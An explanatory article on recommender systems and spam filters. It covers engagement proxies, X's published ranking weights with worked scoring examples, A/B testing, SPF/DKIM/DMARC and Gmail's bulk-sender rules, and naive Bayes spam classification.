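# Recommender systems and spam filters: what they optimise, how they fail, and what this does to their users

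## What are recommender systems and spam filters, and what is each asked to do?

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a particular user from a pool too large for the user to look through. The items may be videos, songs, products, news stories or friends' posts. A spam filter is software that sorts incoming messages, delivering each one to the inbox, moving it to a spam folder, or blocking it before it enters the account. Both are narrow AI, meaning that engineers built each for one kind of task, such as ordering a video feed.

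People encounter these systems many times on an ordinary day, mostly without thinking of them as AI. Recommender systems choose the videos on YouTube's home page, the products shown under the one a shopper is looking at, and the songs in a music service's weekly playlist. They also order the posts on Facebook and Instagram. Spam filters sort email before it reaches the inbox.

Services that use recommender systems have very large audiences. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates and Zuckerberg says Muse accounts have topped*, reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. That count includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly for private messages, so fewer people see a ranked feed on a given day. YouTube has 2 billion viewers a day, according to *Neal Mohan, Chief Executive Officer of YouTube*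 (2026), Alphabet's transcript of a conference talk for investors. Adults in the United Kingdom spent 51 minutes a day on YouTube, not counting viewing on television sets, out of four and a half hours online, according to the communications regulator Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025).

Much of this time goes to items that software picked, according to evidence from an antitrust trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which decided the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta, reports that friends' content accounts for 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Short videos from strangers, selected by a recommender, have mostly replaced it. On TikTok, users spend more than 70% of their time on the For You page, a feed of videos that the app's recommender assembles for each viewer.

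Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages every minute, or about 14 billion a day, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*.

### Learning from past cases

To predict which videos a given person will like, engineers train a model on past cases whose outcome they know, rather than writing the rules themselves. A case might record that a person saw a certain video late in the evening, on a phone, and whether they watched to the end or swiped it away. The model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. The computer puts a past case through the formula and gets a prediction, say a 30% chance that the person watches to the end. It compares the prediction with what happened and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction less wrong. After a huge number of repetitions, the formula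 predicts past cases well, and it predicts new cases well too if they resemble the old ones.

A spam filter can learn in the same way, from messages that somebody has marked as spam or as wanted. It then predicts the probability that a new message is spam.

A model trained like this can learn only what the record contains. If a viewer watches for two hours and regrets it the next morning, but the log doesn't record the regret, those two hours count as a success, and more training on the same log will not change that.

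### Objectives, proxies and errors

A system's objective is the quantity that its engineers build or train it to maximise or minimise. The model above is trained to minimise the gap between prediction and outcome. A recommender must then turn its predictions into an ordered list of items. *How Platform Recommenders Work*, by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, describes the usual solution as a "value model", a formula that gives each item one score by adding up the predicted chances of various user actions, each multiplied by a weight. These actions include clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent, which the industry collectively calls engagement.

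Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. Companies can't directly record how much value a user gets, so they use something they can count. A recent example comes from Meta's results for the third quarter of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, quotes the company's finance chief, Susan Li, on changes to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos. The changes raised the time people spent on Reels by over 4%, partly through "richer watch time signals". That figure doesn't measure whether people were glad to have spent the extra time.

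Companies know about this gap. In the Alphabet transcript, Mohan describes YouTube's recommender as looking at satisfaction over the long term and "not just watch time in the near term". This may well be an improvement, but any measure of satisfaction YouTube uses is also a proxy.

Spam filters also depend on proxies. They are meant to block messages the recipient doesn't want, and the usual proxy for this is whether recipients of similar messages pressed the "report spam" button. Some people press it to get rid of a shop's newsletter they signed up for.

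Errors are easier to define for a filter than for a feed. A false positive is a wanted message treated as spam, and a false negative is a spam message delivered to the inbox. The filter's operator sets a threshold, the spam probability above which the filter hides a message, and moving it trades one kind of error for the other. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 60% hides more spam, but it also hides more job offers and hospital appointments that look a bit like spam.

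A single accuracy figure can mislead. Google states that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing (messages that try to trick people out of passwords or money) and malware. This figure reflects only false negatives, the unwanted messages that get through. A filter that blocked every message would score 100%, so judging Gmail's filter also requires knowing how much wanted mail it blocks.

Users tend to notice a spam filter when it stops working. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* (2026) describes how Gmail's sorting failed for much of the weekend of 24 January 2026. Users saw both kinds of error at once, as promotional mail flooded inboxes and legitimate messages set off security warnings.

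### How the two systems developed

Recommender systems began in email. *Perceptron Collaborative Filtering* (2024) traces the term "collaborative filtering" to Tapestry, an experimental mail system from 1992, and credits the method to Dave Goldberg and colleagues at the research centre Xerox PARC. Collaborative filtering predicts one person's taste from the recorded opinions of many others. In its simplest form, the software finds people whose past ratings agree with yours and suggests things they liked that you have not yet seen.

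GroupLens, a laboratory at the University of Minnesota, built some of the first automated recommenders. In 1996 it formed a company whose clients included Amazon, and in 1997 it opened MovieLens, a website that recommends films from its members' ratings. In 1998 Amazon began comparing items instead of people. A shop with more customers than products has many ratings for each product, so a product's average rating changes slowly and the software does not have to recompute everything whenever a customer's tastes change. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, describes collaborative filtering as still predominant in research and practice.

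The Netflix Prize did a lot to define recommendation as the problem of predicting ratings. Netflix, which then mainly rented out DVDs by post, released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered a million dollars for predictions at least 10% better than its own. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual stars in a hidden test set. In September 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won by cutting this error by 10.06%, from about 0.95 of a star to about 0.86.

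That objective is clear, but it differs from what a viewer needs because it gives as much weight to a film the viewer would never consider as to one that belongs at the top of the list. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) notes that real recommenders present a short ranked list and learn mostly from behaviour such as clicks, plays and purchases ("implicit" feedback), not from star ratings ("explicit" feedback). It cites an estimate that 99% of recommendation tasks in industry use implicit feedback.

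Recommender systems came to rely more on behaviour than on ratings because few people rate anything, while everyone who uses a service produces behavioural data. However, as *Neural Autoregressive Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback* (2016) explains, this data holds only positive signals. It shows how often a user engaged with an item, but a user who never played a film may have thought it looked dreadful or may never have come across it. Platforms have since added some negative signals. Thorburn and colleagues mention Instagram's button for seeing fewer posts of a kind. Like ratings, these signals depend on users making the effort to give them.

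Early mail filters relied on rules, as Gautham Koorma recounts in an article that 150sec republished. They blocked mail that came from known spam servers or contained suspicious phrases. SpamAssassin, the most ambitious of the rule-based programs, checked each message against hundreds of hand-written patterns and raised its spam score for every match. Spammers got round new rules within days by misspelling words or changing servers.

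In 1998, researchers at Stanford and Microsoft described a spam filter that learned from examples. "A Plan for Spam", an essay by the programmer Paul Graham, brought the idea to a wide public in August 2002. Graham's filter counted how often each word appeared in spam and in wanted mail, and combined the counts into a probability that a message was spam. Trained on roughly 4,000 messages of each kind, it let through fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and, by Graham's account, produced no false positives. It sorted only Graham's own mail, which is easier than sorting everyone's. Spam kept growing, and by 2007 some estimates put it at 90% of all email.

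Recommenders started by asking people for their opinions and came to rely on watching what they did. Spam filters moved in the opposite direction, from rules written by experts to recipients' own verdicts on what was spam.

### What users want, and how anyone could tell

Economists describe this difference as one between stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked, and revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour suggests they want. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, uses music as an example. The taste someone professes in conversation is a stated preference, and the record of what they play is a revealed one. Many economists and psychologists trust the record more, because saying you want something doesn't commit you to it. People who say they would pay extra for healthy food may still order the cheap burger every time.

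This was one of the issues in the antitrust case against Meta. The Federal Trade Commission argued that Meta had let its apps get worse, and pointed to unfavourable user surveys and the decline of friends' posts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025), the court found that the surveys mostly reflected the tone of news coverage about Meta, and that Meta had shifted to strangers' videos in response to what consumers preferred. Pixel Envy's blog post *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* quotes the ruling's phrase "whatever users might say they desire" and objects that the account of Meta's experiments is heavily redacted. Readers cannot tell whether Meta measured how good the experience was or only how much of it people consumed. The objection seems fair. Where people spend their time is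 direct evidence on whether Meta held a monopoly, which the court had to decide, but less direct evidence on whether that time did them any good.

*What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, summarises an article by Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, which argues more generally that observing people's choices cannot establish what they want or what is best for them. For example, Ofcom reported that 43% of British children aged 8 to 17 regretted purchases they had made on social media, but someone inferring preferences from a sales log would count each of those purchases as a preference.

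Stated preferences also have problems, because people's answers depend on the question. A third of British adults told Ofcom that the internet is good for society, while 65% thought the benefits of being online outweighed the risks for them personally.

User welfare, or how well a user's life goes, underlies both kinds of preference. Researchers can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, or how anxious they felt yesterday, and compare a group that uses a service with a group that has agreed to stay off it. But health, money and family also affect the answers, so a feed's modest benefit or harm can go undetected unless the sample is very large.

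Another approach is to use the choices people make when they have time to think, such as setting a daily limit on an app before opening it. This avoids relying on impulse, but a wish to look sensible can influence these choices, and people are not always good at predicting what they will enjoy.

Willingness to pay measures the value of the service in money. Researchers often offer people money to give the service up for a few weeks and look for the smallest sum they will take, though this measures willingness to accept, which tends to be higher. Sums of money are easy to add up and compare, but they depend on how rich people are. They can also mislead when the service is a network, because someone whose friends are all on an app might want a good deal of money to leave it, even if they would be happy to see it shut down.

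### Four questions to ask of either system

Nobody can determine users' welfare from logs, so it helps to look at how each system is set up. The answers to these four questions differ between feeds and filters, and sometimes from one feed to another.

1. Who supplies the training signal? It might be a user giving a deliberate verdict, as with the spam button, or a user who is half asleep and still scrolling. It might also be someone with an interest in the result, such as a seller who buys fake reviews.

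2. Who profits from the score? Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and the trade site PPC Land puts the advertising part at $59.36 billion. More time in the feed means more room for advertisements. What a mail provider gains from a well-sorted inbox is less obvious.

3. Who is trying to defeat it? An adversarial sender is someone who changes messages or posts on purpose to get past a filter or up a ranking. Every spam filter faces them. Feeds have them too, mixed in with a much larger number of people who just want an audience.

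4. Can the user see its mistakes? A spam folder is there for anyone to open, although messages that the provider refused outright are not in it. A feed has no folder for the posts that the recommender passed over.

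## How does a recommender decide what to show?

Someone who opens a feed expects posts within about a second, but the platform may have hundreds of millions of items to choose from. Running its best prediction model on every item at every visit would take too much computation, so the software works in stages. Thorburn and colleagues describe the usual sequence. The platform first removes what it doesn't allow (moderation). It then uses a method that needs little computation to pick the few hundred or few thousand items most likely to suit this viewer (candidate generation), scores those with a model that needs much more (ranking), and adjusts the order by further rules (re-ranking).

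The social network X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest place to see how a recommender decides what to show, because outsiders can read much of its code. Twitter released part of its recommender in 2023, the first very large platform to do so in such detail, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). X has since rebuilt the system, and it published the new code on 20 January 2026, as *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) reported. A further release in August included the weights of the value model and made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

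### Moderation and candidate generation

In the notes to its May release, X (2026) describes a service called Grox that classifies posts, for instance as spam or as breaking a policy. Before ranking, X filters out posts that are too old, that the viewer has already seen, or that come from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted. After ranking, it filters out deleted posts, spam and violent material.

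That last filter is stricter for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, counts 26 checks that apply only to these posts. The stricter set includes spam classifiers that X tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this means wrongly flagging more harmless posts. Viewers lose little if X hides a stranger's harmless post, but they have asked to see posts by people they follow. A post can therefore reach its author's followers and nobody else.

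X draws candidate posts from two main sources. It keeps recent posts in memory and looks up those from accounts the viewer follows. Finding good posts from other accounts is harder, so X uses a method called two-tower retrieval.

The "towers" are two neural networks. One turns the viewer (their past actions and some other information) into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. Engineers train the networks together so that a viewer's list and a post's list match well when the viewer is likely to engage with the post. The match is measured by the dot product, which multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the results.

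If each list has three numbers, a viewer's list might be (2, 0, 1). A post with the list (1.5, 0.2, 1) scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 4. A post with the list (0.1, 3, 0.5) scores 2 × 0.1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the software retrieves the first post and not the second. The small demonstration model that X released uses lists of 256 numbers.

This takes little computation because a post's list doesn't depend on who is looking, so the system can compute it once and store it. When a viewer arrives, the system only has to compute one new list and search for the best matches. But the matches are rough because neither network takes both the viewer and the post as input. A post that retrieval misses also can't appear in the feed, however highly the ranking model would have scored it.

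Bekavac and Mayer, who studied the 2025 version of the code, put the number of candidates at about 1,700. In the August 2026 code, the number is a few thousand, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the viewer.

### Ranking by predicted actions

The ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model built by its sister company xAI. The model reads a sequence of the viewer's past actions, such as liking, replying to or sharing posts, much as a chatbot's transformer reads a sequence of words. For each candidate post, it outputs the probability that the viewer will take each of several actions. The May notes list fifteen, including liking, replying, following the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, some of which are amounts (seconds spent looking) rather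 than probabilities.

X's engineers blocked the model from comparing candidate posts with each other, so its predictions for each post depend on the viewer's history and the post itself, not on the rest of the batch. This lets X reuse scores. It stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, which is why a feed often looks similar when someone refreshes it straight away.

The value model then combines the predictions into one number:

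score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(copying the link) + …

Here P is the predicted probability of an action and each w is a weight that people at X have set. Actions that X takes as a bad sign, such as muting the author, have negative weights.

The table shows some of these weights at three dates. The August figures come from *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), an agency's reading of the public repository. A Business Insider reporter's reading of the same code, relayed by Social Media Today, gives the same values for the main actions, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the same values for the actions it discusses. The 2023 figures come from Twitter's own notes, as reported by PostEverywhere, a vendor of posting software. The December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release of the code with an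 AI model's help.

| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | – | – |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| Click | – | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Each second of viewing | – | 0.004 | – |
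| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74 | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

(In 2023 a single prediction, "negative feedback", covered "not interested", mutes and blocks. A dash means that the source for that date gives no figure.)

In 2023, X's recommender gave a reply 27 times as much weight as a like, and 150 times as much if the post's author engaged with the reply. By August 2026, the ratio of reply to like had fallen to 10. But the later model is different and may predict higher or lower probabilities of replies and likes for the same post, so the ratios give only a rough idea of how X's priorities have changed.

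### Why the weights multiply probabilities and not counts

The formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. When the August weights came out, many people misread this, divided 234 by 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The code now has a long comment explaining the mistake.

Suppose X got 5 points for each reply and half a point for each like. The score is then the average number of points X can expect from showing this post to this viewer once. (Adding the averages for replies and likes works even though people often do both, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.) Because the score uses predictions, it can differ between viewers and can rank a post before anyone has reacted to it. A score based on counts of past replies and likes would give every viewer the same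 order and leave new posts at the bottom until somebody found them some other way.

According to a comment in the source file, which Foreground Digital cites, each weight depends on both how much X values an action and how often it happens. Very few viewers copy a link, for example. If likes are 40 times as common as copied links, then weights of 0.5 and 20 give the two actions equal influence on the average score, and we can't infer from the difference between the weights which action X thinks is better for people. Reports are rarer still, so they would hardly affect the score without a huge weight.

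A large negative weight gives users some control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* argued that under the 2023 formula, people can improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they don't want, although more explicit controls would be far better.

### A worked example

Take a viewer with two candidate posts and the August weights. Post A is a holiday photo from an account the viewer follows. The model gives it a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply:

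A = 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20

Post B is a stranger's provocation about something the viewer cares about. The viewer probably won't like it (4%) but may well answer it (6%):

B = 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32

X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which lowers B's score to 0.24. B still ranks first, even though the viewer is five times as likely to like A. This happens only because X treats a reply as a good sign, whatever the reply says, and not because anyone there has decided to promote provocations.

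With the 2023 weights and the same discount, B would have won by much more, 0.62 to 0.37. With December's higher weight for likes, and everything else as in August, the two posts almost tie at 0.246 and 0.242. (If A's author followed the viewer back, X would add a bonus to the reply weight, raising it to 20, and A would win easily with 0.50.)

The example leaves out negative predictions, which can change the ranking. If the model also predicts a chance of about one in 4,400 that the viewer will report B, B's score falls to the same level as A's. At one in a thousand, it falls to 0.06. How high provocative posts rank therefore depends heavily on how well the model predicts rare events, and on whether annoyed viewers press a button such as "report" or type an angry reply. At X, they often replied. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes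 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, calling the reply predictor the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait.

### Re-ranking and the final list

After adding up a post's score, X adjusts it in several ways. One adjustment lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. It also lowers the scores of replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows, but not of those accounts' original posts.

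A second rule stops one author from filling the feed. The author's first post keeps 100% of its score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on towards a floor of 25%. These numbers fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's posts that the software has already counted.

X also reserves some room for posts that few people have seen. The August code could raise one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to about fifteenth or sixteenth place. Without something like this, new authors would depend entirely on a model that has little evidence about them. Another step is the first to compare the posts with each other, and it skips some that closely resemble higher-placed ones. A single setting, 0.65 in August, controls how much weight this step gives to score and how much to variety. At 1, only score counts.

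Fifty posts go to the final visibility check, fifteen more than needed, so that removals don't leave gaps. The advertising software can then reorder the posts again so that advertisements appear beside material the advertisers will accept.

People wrote the rules in this last stage and chose the weights, and both have a large effect on the order in which posts appear. X states in its May notes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That may be accurate about the transformer, which learns from behaviour what each viewer responds to.

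### What YouTube, Meta and TikTok have disclosed

No other large platform has published weights like X's. Outsiders know about the other platforms' objectives only from company statements, a few engineering papers and leaks.

YouTube at first ranked videos largely by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a ranking model that predicted how long a viewer would watch each video if it were shown, so videos that many people opened but soon abandoned scored badly. YouTube also surveys viewers, according to *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (Goodrow, 2021). It asks some of them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their watch time as "valued" only if they give it four or five. Few people respond, so another model predicts how everyone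 else would have rated the video.

The New York Times article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (Smith, 2021) printed a simplified version of TikTok's formula from a leaked internal document. The formula has the same form as X's, with terms for the chance of a like, the chance of a comment, the chance that the video plays and the expected playing time. The printed version did not include the weights. Viewing time has a minor role in X's August code, where 125 seconds of predicted viewing add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

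Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes Facebook's goal in general terms, as showing people posts from the people, interests and ideas "that you find valuable". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that a points system Facebook introduced in 2018 gave one point for a like, five for a plain reshare and thirty for a substantial comment. Meta has also described asking users in surveys whether a post was worth their time and using a model to predict their answers, much as YouTube does.

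A predicted survey answer enters the value model as another weighted term, like a predicted click. If the weight is large, the survey answer can lower the ranking of videos that people watch and regret. But a company can truthfully say that its ranking takes satisfaction into account even if the weight is tiny, so we learn little from knowing that a feed uses surveys unless we also know the weight.

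### How A/B tests choose the weights

The relative weights of different actions, such as whether a reply is worth ten likes, can't be worked out from first principles. According to Twitter's notes to the 2023 release, its engineers first set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them from time to time to improve the company's metrics.

Companies use A/B tests to make such adjustments. The software splits users at random and gives one group a reply weight of, say, 5 and another a weight of 6, with everything else the same. After a week or two, analysts compare the groups on the numbers the company follows, such as time spent or how many people come back each day. If the group with 6 does better, everyone gets 6. Since the groups differ only by chance and by the weight, a better result is good evidence that the weight caused the improvement.

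Mick's record of the "not interested" weight looks like this sort of tuning. The weight went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, two steps of exactly 10%, and later from −53.07 to −55.72, a step of 5%. Somebody seems to be adjusting it in small steps and checking the effect, though Mick gives only the values, not X's reasons.

A/B tests are much better at detecting some effects than others. Suppose each group has a million users, whose daily time in the app has a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 30 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 0.04 minutes, so the test can easily detect a gain of ten seconds a day. Suppose also that a thousand people in each group rate their satisfaction on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of one point. The standard error is then √(2/1,000), or about 0.045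 points, and the test will probably miss a drop of less than about a tenth of a point. A change that adds ten seconds and leaves people slightly less satisfied will therefore look like a success, even to an analyst who checks both measures.

A small test also can't show how authors will respond to new weights. If only 1% of viewers get the new weights, authors have no reason to post differently. They may do so once all viewers get them, after the test has ended.

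### What published code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer studied how much an outsider can learn from code like X's. The 2025 release ran to roughly 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to its source. On the path that live requests take, they found 13 places where the code depended on a model, service, list or setting that the release did not contain. The parts that decide which posts to filter and how to rank them were among the hardest to inspect. Even when a number was visible, it wasn't always the one in use. For example, the 0.75 discount for strangers was a default that X's live system could override.

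The August 2026 release filled some of these gaps, most obviously the weights. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists what X still holds back, including the instructions given to Grox, the advertising auction and several severity cutoffs for violations, which X replaced with the placeholder 9.99. In early December Mick found another gap. X had begun to label posts that fish for replies, and X says it doesn't count predicted replies for those posts, but the final switch for this rule isn't in the public code.

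X also left out the trained numbers inside its live ranking model, which is probably the largest omission. It supplies a two-layer miniature version that anyone can run, but the miniature's predictions needn't match the live model's. An outsider can therefore know that X multiplies the chance of a reply by 5 without knowing which posts the live model rates as likely to get one. The worked example above uses real weights with invented probabilities.

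Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is what X runs. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the 2023 release highly redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were fake. Since August, frequent posters have had a partial check, a settings page called "Under the Hood" where they can download a file showing whether X has applied any labels to their account or posts.

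## How does a spam filter decide what to hide?

A spam filter judges each message separately and delivers it to the inbox, sends it to the spam folder or refuses it, whereas a feed recommender ranks posts.

When a garden centre emails a spring offer to 20,000 customers with Gmail addresses, Gmail checks where the message came from, how the sender has behaved before, what the message contains, and how people have reacted to similar mail. Google tells senders about these checks but doesn't publish the model that combines them, so outsiders can't work through its calculations as they can with X's value model or with the early text filters, whose inventors published the whole method.

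### Checking who sent the message

The basic email protocols let a sending server put any domain (the part of an address after the @) in the sender's address, but three standards add checks.

- **SPF** lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, as Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, sets out.
- **DKIM**, which Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, describe, adds a cryptographic signature. The receiving server looks up the signing domain's public key and uses it to confirm that nobody has changed the signed content.
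- **DMARC** requires that a domain which passed SPF or DKIM match the one in the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner tell receivers how to treat mail that fails.

DMARC matters because a scammer can register a domain, set up SPF and DKIM for it correctly, and still put a bank's address in the "From" line.

But a swindler who uses a lookalike of the bank's domain can pass all three checks. Herr and Levine (2026) warn in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current version of the standard, that a pass doesn't make a message safe or wanted. Some authorised mail also fails, so a failure doesn't prove forgery. Receivers therefore commonly treat the result as one input among several.

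### Reputation and the rules for bulk mail

Once Gmail knows that a message came from the garden centre, it can consider the garden centre's record. Google's *Email sender guidelines* describe reputations for both domains and IP addresses (the numerical addresses of sending servers). If several firms send from one IP address, each firm's behaviour affects the others' reputation. Google advises senders to start with small volumes and increase them slowly, because a sudden jump can cause delivery problems. Mail from someone in the recipient's contacts is less likely to go to spam.

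When users report messages as spam, the sending domain's reputation falls. Google asks bulk senders to keep the share of their messages that are reported below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%. For the garden centre's 20,000 messages, those limits are about 20 and 60 reports, so a few dozen customers can make it harder for the garden centre to reach all the others.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender that does this once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Bulk senders must set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and their marketing messages must let people unsubscribe with one click. These rules date from February 2024. In November 2025 Google began to enforce them more strictly, and its measures include refusing messages.

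The penalty depends on the rule. Faulty authentication can get a message refused or sent to the spam folder. Senders who leave out the unsubscribe button lose access to Google's help with delivery problems, but the omission doesn't directly get their messages refused or sent to spam. Senders whose spam rate exceeds 0.3% also lose this help until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. Google also warns that people are more likely to report unwanted mail as spam if it lacks one-click unsubscribe. The button probably makes spam reports more informative too, because people who are merely tired of a newsletter can unsubscribe instead of reporting it.

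Yahoo has similar rules but doesn't specify how many emails count as bulk, according to GMass, a vendor of mailing software. Microsoft followed in May 2025, according to another vendor's checklist, *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*.

A sender's status can also exempt it from filtering. *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* (Campbell, August 2026) reports one such exemption.

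### Classifying the text: naive Bayes

The classic way to judge a message's content is with a naive Bayes classifier. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft used one in the 1998 filter they describe in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, and Graham used one in the simpler filter in *A Plan for Spam*.

The filter needs the probability that a message is spam, given the words in it. Bayes' theorem gives

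P(spam | words) = P(words | spam) × P(spam) / P(words)

and the same holds with "wanted" in place of "spam". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(words):

P(spam | words) / P(wanted | words) = [P(spam) / P(wanted)] × [P(words | spam) / P(words | wanted)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the message is spam once the filter has read it. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the filter reads it. The second factor is how many times as common this combination of words is in spam as in wanted mail.

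Nobody can measure that second factor directly. Sahami and colleagues used 500 yes-or-no features, such as whether a given word appears. These can combine in 2⁵⁰⁰ ways, a number with 151 digits, so almost every new message has a combination the filter has never seen.

The "naive" step is to assume that, within spam and within wanted mail, each word appears independently of the others. The probability of a combination is then the product of the probabilities of its parts, so

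posterior odds = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

where each r is how many times as common one word is in spam as in wanted mail. These ratios come from counting words in old messages. (The 1998 filter also counted a word's absence as evidence. Graham's used only words that were present.)

Suppose spam and wanted mail are equally common, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A message contains one word that is 10 times as common in spam as in wanted mail, and another that is 100 times as common. The posterior odds are 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000 to 1, so the probability of spam is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

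The prior odds can affect the result as much as a word can. In one week, a user in the 1998 study received 45 junk messages and 177 wanted ones, so the prior odds of junk were about 1 to 4. With those odds, the same two words give posterior odds of about 254 to 1, or a 0.996 probability that the message is junk.

Graham's formula does the same calculation with even prior odds, but uses probabilities. Each word gets a spam probability p = r/(1 + r), and the filter divides the product of all the p's by the sum of that product and the product of all the (1 − p)'s. Graham doubled every count from wanted mail to make false positives less likely. This halves each ratio, so the odds in the example fall from 1,000 to 5 × 50 = 250. Graham also kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99, and used only the fifteen words whose p was furthest from 0.5.

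The filter also counts words that suggest a message is wanted. One real spam in Graham's essay contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each with a spam probability of 0.99. It also contained "shortest" and "mandatory", at about 0.05 each, and several other words more typical of wanted mail. The fifteen words together gave a probability of 0.9027, just above the 0.9 threshold Graham's filter used for spam.

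The same formula can use evidence other than words. Sahami and colleagues added about 35 phrases (such as "be over 21") and 20 other features, including whether the message arrived at night or had an attachment. In a test on 251 messages, the filter that used only words hid 6.6% of the wanted mail. The filter that used all the features hid none of the wanted mail and caught 98.3% of the junk.

That test used mail from existing folders, so it left out many messages that people had wanted to read once and then deleted. When the researchers tried the filter on everything one user received in a week, it caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and hid 3 of the 177 wanted ones. One of the three was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...". The other two were news stories that didn't matter much to the user.

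### How sure the filter has to be

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let delivering a spam message cost 1, and let hiding a wanted message cost c. If the probability of spam is p, then hiding the message has an expected cost of c × (1 − p), because it does harm only if the message was wanted. Delivering it has an expected cost of p. Hiding is the better choice when

p > c × (1 − p), which is the same as p > c/(1 + c).

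In terms of odds, the filter should hide a message when the odds of spam exceed c.

Sahami and colleagues set the threshold at 0.999, which corresponds to c = 999. Losing one wanted message therefore counts as much as receiving 999 spam messages. With even prior odds, the odds that the example message is spam are 1,000 to 1, just above 999 to 1, so the filter would hide it. The filter would deliver the same message if it used the prior odds of the user in the study.

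Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, pointed out that c depends on what happens to a hidden message. If the filter deletes it, 999 is reasonable. They also considered a filter that returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, with the answer to a riddle ("the capital of France") in the subject line. For this filter they set c at 9, which gives a threshold of 0.9, because the sender loses only a little time. Graham also used 0.9, and thought that for most users missing a wanted email was "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam, which is consistent with a c of 9.

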